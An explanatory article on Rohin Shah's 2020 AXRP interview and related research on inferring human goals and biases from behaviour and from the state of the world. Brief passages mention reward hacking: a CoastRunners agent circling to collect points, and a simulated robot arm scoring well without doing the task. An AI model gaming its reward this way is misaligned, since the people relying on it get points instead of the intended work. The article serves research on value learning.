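# Rohin Shah on learning human biases: the AXRP interview of December 2020 and the research behind it

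## The interview and the problem of inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future. Filan launched the podcast in December 2020 while he was a doctoral candidate at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). The archive of AXRP (2020) lists three episodes under 11 December 2020. One is an interview with Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI and soon to be a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. They discuss *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which Shah wrote with Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan for the machine-learning conference ICML.

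The paper is about machines that infer what people want from their behaviour. People tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a machine that assumes every action is intended will sometimes infer that a mistake was what they wanted. Shah and his co-authors asked whether a machine could learn people's goals and the pattern of their mistakes at the same time.

### Reading goals from behaviour

The paper takes its terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a reward function represents an agent's goal. The function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. Ordinarily a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Designers often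 get the reward function wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent trained on the game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this process: the machine observes the policy, or samples of it, and infers a reward function that would account for it. A machine that knows the goal can look for better ways to reach it and pursue it in situations nobody has demonstrated, whereas one that only copies behaviour does no better than the original. IRL is one technique within value learning, the approach to AI safety in which a system learns what people want and acts on it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, still described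 inference from behaviour as the main method in that field.

Any such inference needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The crudest assumption is that people always take the best action available. A more forgiving one, and the usual choice in IRL, is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person takes the better one about 73% of the time. If the gap is 5 instead of 1, they take it more than 99% of the time. Under this model, people make mistakes at random, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

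Filan suggested that the variety of human failings might be an argument for Boltzmann rationality, since it assumes so little about how people go wrong. Shah replied that the model with the fewest assumptions has people choosing uniformly at random, in which case their actions carry no information about their goals. Otherwise he mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and Boltzmann rationality does both, but he had a reservation about how it handles mistakes that are not random.

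### Mistakes with a pattern

In the interview, Shah gave the example of a person choosing between one chocolate in 30 days and two in 31. The person may well choose the two. Thirty days later, when the choice is between one chocolate now and two tomorrow, the same person takes the one. Psychologists and economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first days of waiting and more gently after that. As an illustration, a person might value a reward at its amount divided by (1 + 2t), where t is the delay in days.

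| Choice | Smaller, sooner | Larger, later |
|---|---|---|
| One chocolate now, or two tomorrow | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| One chocolate in 30 days, or two in 31 | 1/61 ≈ 0.016 | 2/63 ≈ 0.032 |

With this formula, the person prefers the two chocolates until the day the first one is due, when they switch to preferring that one.

An agent with a constant discount rate would never do that. For such an agent, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fixed factor d. Preferring one chocolate now to two tomorrow requires 1 > 2d, so d must be below 0.5. Preferring two in 31 days to one in 30 requires 2d³¹ > d³⁰, so d must be above 0.5. No value of d satisfies both conditions, because the first thirty days shrink the value of both options by the same proportion and so cannot change which one the agent prefers.

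This is a systematic bias, a departure from the best action that follows a pattern, and a Boltzmann model handles it badly. Suppose the two chocolates tomorrow are worth 2 to the person and the one today is worth 1, but the person takes the one today twenty times out of twenty. Under the correct values, the model gives this record a probability of about four in a trillion. Swapping the values makes the record nearly 500 million times more probable, so the machine infers that the person likes one chocolate better than two. Shah compared the true reward function, seen through this model, to a coin that comes up tails every time the person reaches a certain situation. Filan added that a machine would instead conclude that the person prefers the action.

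When researchers know the bias, they can build it into the model, and several groups have done so for hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. But it is hard to pick the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some sleepless nights. The student's mistake is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A machine that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

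### Planner and reward

The alternative is to treat the bias as a second unknown. A planner is the process that turns a reward function and a model of the world into a policy, and a person's biases are part of their planner. An overconfident person's planner, for instance, picks actions that are unlikely to work as though they were likely to. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The machine observes π and has to infer R, which it cannot do without learning something about p.

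Filan doubted that bias belonged most naturally in the planner, since many of the errors psychologists study are false beliefs about the world. Shah answered that a false belief can be treated as part of the planner, which then takes in the true state of the world, distorts it, and plans using the distorted version. He granted that this describes the human brain poorly, since the brain contains no accurate copy of the world to distort.

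Filan's more serious objection was that the task looked impossible, because someone who pursues a reward function perfectly behaves exactly like someone who does the worst possible thing by the opposite reward function. A traveller who always takes the left-hand road may like where it goes and choose well, or she may loathe where it goes and choose as badly as possible. A machine that concluded the second and tried to help her would always send her down the right-hand road. Shah agreed that this was a real problem for any method that makes no further assumptions, and his team added some.

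Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general form of the objection. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Since this works for any R, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same too. Other uncertainties disappear once the machine has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. More watching does not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their theorem already assumes that the machine knows the person's whole policy, which is what they would do in every possible situation.

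A machine that guesses the wrong reward function can have very high regret, which is the reward a policy forgoes compared with the best policy. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Observed behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because it doesn't rule out any. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply any statement about what ought to be without a further premise.

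### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper explaining why Occam's razor, which scientists usually use to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, fails to rule out strange hypotheses such as a planner that ignores its reward function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they give three explanations that fit any policy.

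The first combines the planner that ignores reward with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the chocolate-eater wants nothing. In the second, the planner is greedy, taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The chocolate-eater then wanted exactly one chocolate at that exact time, and has never made a mistake. The third reverses both signs. The planner is anti-greedy, taking the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns −1 to whatever the person does. The chocolate-eater then always does what they hate. A machine that served the second reward function would help people repeat their errors, and one that served the third would try to stop them doing anything they now do.

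All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair can therefore never be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations are close to that minimum length because each consists of the policy plus a few extra instructions, such as "return zero" or "pick the largest". The argument also applies to the explanation we would like the machine to find. Negating both a sensible reward function and its planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

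Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that a sensible explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such effect in every situation. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational.

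This part of the case is weaker. A sensible explanation of human behaviour is long, but it is not necessarily longer than the shortest program for that behaviour, which must also be enormous and might conceivably involve something like real goals and real biases. The argument from reversing the signs does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, the version with its signs reversed would be only slightly more complex.

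The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which elementary steps like changing a sign take little code, but they concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves at least one degenerate explanation, the planner that ignores reward, which runs as quickly as the policy itself. In a note introducing Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah wrote that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties on complicated models that machine-learning engineers use in practice. He still took it as a sign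 that regularisation would not be enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the machine needs a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which it cannot get from observation alone. People evidently have such beliefs, because they constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Looking inside the agent may help, but the machine would still need a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want the money and be going by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confident manner to mean that his hand is even stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer could tell which goal she had if one step of her decision procedure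 were known to estimate the odds from the cards, but nobody has labelled the steps in a human brain.

People disagree about how much one has to assume. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought a little common sense would be enough. The commenter argued that if a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, that is good evidence against any theory that he wants the opposite of what he does. Armstrong replied that it is easy to rule out a handful of absurd reward functions, but a great many others are also simpler than the true one, and excluding them all comes close to writing out the true one by hand.

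Shah's own early thoughts on the puzzle were more practical. He suggested that a bias, unlike a preference, turns up across many tasks with different goals. A machine that observes a person at several tasks could therefore look for one planner that fits all of them and needs only a simple reward function for each new task. He thought this test would probably rule out the degenerate explanations but not the mirror image of the sensible one, so he proposed choosing between these two by assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. For the case where a machine must interpret all of a person's behaviour without dividing it into tasks, he had only suggestions that he considered hacks.

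## Learning a person's biases from data: the gridworld experiment

Shah and colleagues' Assumption 1 is that a person uses the same planner in sufficiently similar environments. Shah told Filan that he could not state this formally, because a planner that follows one rule when a ball is on top of a vase and another when it isn't is still technically a single planner. In the code, one neural network had to account for the person's behaviour in every environment. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so in practice this favoured simple planners. The assumption is still strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

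Assuming a shared planner does not rule out the possibility that the person has the opposite goal and does as badly as possible at it, so the team added one of two further assumptions. Assumption 2a is that the person is close to optimal. Assumption 2b is that the machine is given the person's goals in some of the tasks, and so can learn how their behaviour there departs from optimal.

Filan thought 2b was less unrealistic than it sounds. Economists sometimes pay experimental subjects in lottery tickets. Two tickets give double the chance of winning, so the experimenter knows that they are worth twice as much as one ticket to any subject who wants the prize.

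### Training a planner

To learn a planner from data, the team needed one that a computer could adjust in small steps. They began with value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best policy in a small environment whose rewards are known. It repeatedly updates the value of each action a in each situation s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The sum runs over every situation that might come next, and taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the person will act as well as possible once there. After enough rounds the values settle, and the best policy is to take the highest-valued action in each situation.

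A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network whose layers imitate these rounds. On a grid, a move can only lead to a nearby square, so a convolution, which combines each square with its neighbours, can compute the sum. A pooling layer then takes the maximum. The convolution's weights encode how likely each move is to succeed. Training can make those weights differ from the true probabilities, which lets the network imitate, for instance, someone who overestimates their chances of success.

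Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps to reduce an error. The team could use it to adjust the network's weights, with the rewards fixed, until the network's predicted actions matched the person's, or they could fix the weights and adjust the rewards.

Algorithm 1 trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then searches for the rewards that would make it behave as the person did in the remaining tasks. In the interview, Shah said about half the tasks had known rewards, but in the published experiment 7,000 out of 8,000 did.

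Algorithm 2 isn't given any rewards and relies on the person being close to optimal. Before using any of the person's behaviour, it generates 7,000 random tasks, computes the best policy for each, and trains the planner to imitate those policies. It then makes an initial estimate of the person's rewards as if the person were optimal. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour better. Because the planner starts out near-optimal, it should learn the person's biases without ending up at the mirror image.

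Filan asked why the method used the near-optimality assumption only to set the planner's starting weights. How far the planner then drifts depends on incidental choices such as the length of training and the step size. An alternative is regularisation, which would penalise the planner throughout training for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah replied that starting from the optimum was the first approach that had occurred to him, and that it seemed to work reasonably well. He had never considered regularisation, and he agreed that it looked like the better approach.

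### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues used simulated people rather than real ones, so they knew the true rewards and could check their results against them. The simulated people moved around randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes went sideways instead of in the chosen direction.

The researchers programmed five biases. A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way. A sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An overconfident agent passes close to penalties because it underestimates the risk of slipping, while an underconfident one makes wide detours around penalties it would probably never have hit. A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it misses the best reward if it is far away. The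 researchers also included an optimal agent and a noisy version of each of the six that chooses by the Boltzmann rule, for a total of twelve simulated people.

Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and the team averaged the results over 10 runs. They scored the inferred rewards by computing the best policy for them and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that policy collected. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and then inferred rewards with it, so that the network's imprecision would affect every method equally. They also ran one exact planner, a version of value iteration that assumes an optimal person and uses no learned network.

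| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (most rewards known) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from optimal) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Network, person assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, person assumed optimal | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Exact planner, person assumed optimal | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

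On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but the advantage varied. For people without noise, the network that assumed optimality did as well as either learning algorithm, even though five of these six people were biased. This is partly because of the scoring. Shah told Filan that success on these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square shows where it is, even after taking an odd route.

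Algorithm 1's lead over Algorithm 2 comes largely from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, on whom Algorithm 1 scored about 98.5% and Algorithm 2 about 76%. Algorithm 1 did worse with the noisy overconfident agent, at 79.2% against 86.3%. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The paper attributes this to the advantage Algorithm 2 gets from assuming that people plan near-optimally, which was true of most of the simulated people. That advantage would shrink with people who plan badly.

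The last row of the table shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the optimal start, nothing steers the training towards a sensible planner, and the inferred rewards did about as well as random ones. Yet this version was the best at predicting the simulated people's actions, so an engineer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one with useless rewards. To test prediction, the team moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and measured how often each method's planner and rewards together predicted a person's next action. For the optimal agent, the version without the optimal start was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2, and it also came first for all the other simulated people. The exact planner, which recovered 98.1% of the optimal agent's reward, predicted only 25.7% of its actions, partly because several actions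 are often equally good.

### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They based this on the optimal agent, for which the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but their full results list that figure for a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. Algorithm 2 as they define it scored 88.5%.

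Approximation thus lowered the score by about 10 or 11 percentage points. Learning raised it by 7 to 10 points on average compared with assuming Boltzmann rationality, and by about 20 compared with assuming optimality, so "dwarfed" is too strong. The comparison also favours the exact planner, because it uses the one agent for which that planner's assumption is exactly right. When the same agent acted with noise, the exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7%, presumably because every random misstep counts as deliberate under a model of perfect planning. Algorithm 2 scored 91.3% on the noisy agent.

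The claim is better supported for people who act without noise, since the exact planner beat both learning algorithms even when those people were biased. But real people act inconsistently, and the natural comparison for a learned planner is an exact Boltzmann planner, which the team did not test. Shah told Filan that an exact Boltzmann planner would do better than the network trained to imitate Boltzmann behaviour. If being exact added the same 10 points or so, it would roughly match Algorithm 1 without needing any known rewards.

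### Wrong models of people

That possibility helps Filan's case for the Boltzmann model as a default. In the experiment, the Boltzmann assumption never scored below 70% on any agent, while the assumption of optimality fell as low as 7%. Shah expected a Boltzmann model to need more data than a model with the right bias. The results for the noisy hyperbolic discounters support his reservation about systematic mistakes, since the Boltzmann assumption scored about 76% on them, more than 20 points behind Algorithm 1.

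The more rational a Boltzmann model assumes people are, the more a repeated mistake distorts its estimate of what they want. Researchers often represent this assumption with a coefficient β, so that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal ones. In the chocolate example β was 1, and swapping the two values made twenty identical mistakes nearly 500 million times more probable. At β = 0.1 the swap would make them only about seven times more probable, and a little other evidence could outweigh that. But lowering β also makes good choices weaker evidence of what a person wants.

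The simulations and user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) support measuring β instead of guessing it. Fitting β to data for each kind of feedback, such as demonstrations or answers to comparison questions, improved reward learning even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality severely impaired reward learning.

A well-chosen β may still not be enough. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a range of biases in small environments where they could calculate exactly what a machine should infer. They found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. In one example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off, and the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

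Their other results are more encouraging. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When the machine modeled the bias exactly, irrational people's behavior could even reveal more about their goals than rational people's. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals, so the machine learned almost nothing about those goals. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merge normally otherwise, so the machine could learn how much speed mattered to them.

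*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews two theoretical results that describe the danger more precisely. In 2022 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong rewards. An assumption of Boltzmann rationality reliably leads to the right policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The chocolate-eater, who always takes the one chocolate today, does not meet that condition. In 2023 Joey Hong and colleagues showed that where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, even a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. This result describes what can happen in bad cases, so it is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model is often good enough.

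### Between assuming a bias and learning everything

Shah and colleagues ended by calling for a middle ground between learning the whole planner and fixing it in advance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) offers one for drivers who do not notice everything on the road. It takes most of the planner from cognitive science. In its model, a driver weighs how much each object matters to the plan against the effort of keeping track of it, attends to a few objects, and plans as if the others were not there. The machine only has to estimate a few weights for the driver's habits of attention, such as a tendency to ignore ice.

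In a small gridworld, this method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well. It did worse with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them whatever their habits. In scenes from a dataset of real traffic, 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate three such weights. Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain an ice-ignoring driver with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which could account for the behaviour only as a liking for ice. The resulting policy was more erratic than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. So far the method infers biases only when the rewards are already known, while a value learner would need to infer the rewards too, and the team has tested it only on simulated drivers.

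Schwarzer and colleagues instead dropped the planner. They trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. On the 2019 gridworlds, the network took in the positions of the walls and the person's action probabilities at every square, and output a reward for each square. They kept the original budget of 8,000 tasks, using 5,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for the test, and ran 30 trials. For all twelve simulated people, the method came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1.

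With the same number of known rewards, a different network removed most of the loss. As Schwarzer and colleagues suspect, the obstacle in the 2019 experiment was probably the VIN and the difficulty of working backwards through it, rather than the biases hiding the rewards.

Their method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrator only gestured towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. But the training data included 10,000 labelled situations for each of 1,280 tasks. When the robot explored situations that the labels didn't cover, it sometimes found ways to score well without doing the task.

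The method still needs known rewards, which are hard to obtain for real people. Chan and colleagues used simulations instead of asking volunteers for both their behaviour and their goals, because experimenters have to infer people's goals from what they do or say. If experimenters misjudge the biases that affect either, their labels will be wrong and the error won't be detectable from the data. Lottery tickets avoid some of this problem, but only for choices that an experimenter can pay for.

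The method also requires people to behave the same way after training as during it, which someone who is still finding out what they like does not do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film-watcher who tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The paper proves what an observer could infer from such a person under two models of learning.

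In one model, the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can find out which action the learner prefers, but not how much they value the others. A person who picks the same action every time might think the rest worthless, or might like them all equally. In the other model, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. Their occasional inferior choices show how they rank the alternatives, so the observer can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often they take each action. If the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices observed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have not tested this on data. Their Boltzmann learner also has no lasting bias, so the proof does not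 cover someone who keeps making the same mistake.

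## Reading preferences from the state of the world

All the methods so far learn by watching people act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper that the interview does not discuss, proposes a method for learning from the results of people's actions instead. People have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives and have already arranged it to suit themselves, so a robot that understands how the world works could learn something about their preferences from a single snapshot.

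Reward functions often leave out what a robot should not do. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) addresses this problem. In its example, a robot waiter earns one point for each dish it serves, and nothing in that reward function discourages it from knocking over the wine bottles in its hurry. Designers forget to specify such preferences because the room already satisfies them. One remedy is to penalise the robot for any effect on its surroundings, but this also rules out effects that people want. A robot asked for coffee might go out and buy a cup, because making one would use up water.

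In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. To use numbers that are not from the paper, suppose Alice would have a 1/2 chance of breaking the vase on each trip if she were indifferent to it, and would always walk around it if she cared. After five trips, the probability that the vase was still intact would be (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, if she were indifferent and 1 if she cared. A robot that started with even odds should now be 32/33, or about 97%, confident that she cares.

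If the vase had stood in a corner that Alice never passes, it would have survived the five trips in either case, and the robot's odds would have stayed even. Similarly, dust settles on a vase whatever its owner wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence that Alice likes dust.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It treats the reward for a situation s as a weighted sum of features, r(s) = θ · f(s). The features f might include the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The robot has to infer the weights θ.

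For any choice of weights, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of each action Alice might have taken, and the robot's knowledge of the world gives the probability of each result. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole past, and adding up every past that ends in the present state s₀ gives the probability of that state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the present state more likely. For each possible past, it calculates how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would change the weights if the robot had watched Alice live through that past. It averages these changes, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the present state and the current weights. It then repeats the process with the new weights. There are usually too many pasts to list, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming to build up the totals one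 time step at a time.

A robot that maximised the inferred reward alone would often stand still, because the algorithm tends to give the highest reward to the state the robot found. Shah and colleagues therefore add the result to the reward for the stated task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_spec holds the weights Alice specified, and λ controls how much they count.

### Tests on small grids

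The team compared RLSP with three alternatives in five small gridworlds, one of which had an easy and a hard version. The first alternative follows only the stated reward. The second, a deviation penalty, also discourages any change to the features of the starting state. The third, a reachability penalty developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, discourages the robot from making other situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. In these tests, the RLSP robot knew where Alice had started.

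| Test | Stated reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
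| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays in one place. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken. It gave no weight to the train's position, which did not help explain the present state.

In the apple test, the stated reward was zero, and the only clue to what Alice wanted was a basket that had been empty when she started and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. The penalties can only discourage a robot from acting, so a robot using them had no reason to pick any.

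In the battery tests, the train stops unless someone puts in a new battery every ten steps, and Alice has already used one of her two batteries. The stated reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version but covers only the purple door in the hard one. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. The RLSP robot delivered the remaining battery in both versions, although it could not tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries.

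In the last room the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's, and the RLSP robot broke it. The algorithm correctly treated the intact vase as very weak evidence of Alice's preferences, as in the example with the corner. But it keeps only its best estimate of each weight, which is close to zero when there is little evidence, so the robot acts as if Alice were certainly indifferent to the vase. A robot that kept track of its uncertainty could avoid the vase or ask her about it. Shah and colleagues tried a version that samples many plausible reward functions, but they averaged the samples into a single estimate and dropped the method because it was slower and noisier. They left cautious planning and asking questions to future work.

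### An unknown past

A real robot would rarely know where Alice had started, so the team repeated the tests, treating every starting state as equally likely. RLSP still succeeded in every test it had passed before. Its penalty for broken vases was smaller, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. Its reward for apples in the basket also shrank, since one or two might have been there from the beginning.

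The extra uncertainty corrected two mistakes. When the robot knew the starting point, it inferred a slight liking for carpets, because most of the routes that fitted the evidence happened to cross them. With many more routes to consider, the inferred liking almost disappeared. The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was now evidence that she cared about it. This success was partly luck, because the robot reached the right answer by considering a journey that Alice never made.

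The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. In the illustration above, a robot that assumed one trip instead of five would be only 67% confident that she cared about the vase, while one that assumed ten would be 99.9% confident. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests. The robot learned little when it assumed too short a time, but when it assumed too long a time it still learned what to avoid and only got worse at inferring tasks. For example, a robot that assumed Alice had spent 100 steps in the orchard and saw that she had picked only two apples would infer that she did not want them much.

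### Keeping things as they are

Adding the two rewards is a crude way to combine them. Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change, whereas the inferred reward mostly favours leaving things alone, so conflict is predictable. The robot may also carry on with a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's own errand, such as reaching the black door, from her background conditions, such as keeping vases intact, and giving the robot only the background conditions. They propose doing this by comparing several people with different errands but the same background conditions, though they did not test it.

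Shah wrote his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, on this idea. CHAI announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) as he moved to DeepMind. The dissertation includes a theoretical analysis showing that the final state is especially informative about what should not be changed. This is useful because people are likely to forget to specify it. Shah calls the corresponding weakness a "status quo bias". To address it, he proposes using the inferred reward as the robot's starting belief in an assistance game, where the robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The robot then updates that belief as the two interact.

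RLSP would not infer preferences that people have made no effort to satisfy. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

### Traces of bias

RLSP relies on the Boltzmann model, which treats systematic mistakes as intended, so it would presumably mistake the effects of a bias for preferences, although Shah and colleagues do not test this. The apple test suggests how this could happen. A robot that finds a barely started paper on a student's desk, and knows she has had a month to write it, would infer that she does not much care about finishing, by the same reasoning it applied to the two apples. If she had instead underestimated the work, the inference would be wrong.

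Such an error is also harder to correct from a snapshot. The bias-learning experiment relied on one planner explaining a person's behaviour across thousands of tasks, whereas the unfinished paper is a single outcome with no record of the choices behind it. A similar problem arises without bias. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the room how clean he wants it.

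Robin Chauhan raised a broader version of this objection when he interviewed Shah on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. Chauhan pointed out that the world contains hunger and traffic accidents, which nobody wants a robot to preserve. Shah replied that a robot that could observe the whole world would also notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, and would infer that people care about eating. But if it assumed people were noisily rational, it might conclude from aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about whether people elsewhere are fed. Shah said this was perhaps not what we would want it to learn, but was in some sense accurate, judging by those countries' actions.

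### Simulating backwards

The 2019 algorithm needs an exact model of the world and a hand-written list of features, and it works only in environments small enough to enumerate. Lindner and colleagues relaxed some of these requirements in Deep RLSP, which samples a few hundred possible pasts instead of adding up all of them. One neural network estimates which action led to the present state, and another estimates the state before that action. Repeating these two steps from each earlier state builds a simulated past, working backwards from the present.

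The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using the behaviour the current reward function would produce, and compares the two sequences. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The vase is intact now, so it stays intact throughout the backward simulation, but Alice breaks it in the forward one. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for broken vases. It began with pasts one step long and worked up to ten. Longer pasts gave worse results, probably because small errors in the backward guesses accumulated.

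Lindner and colleagues first trained a network to summarise states as 30 numbers, then used those numbers as the features for the reward function. They did this because a network that learned the whole reward function from one state might have assigned 1 to that state and 0 to everything else, which resembles the greedy explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann showed would fit any behaviour. The method still needed a simulator to run events forwards.

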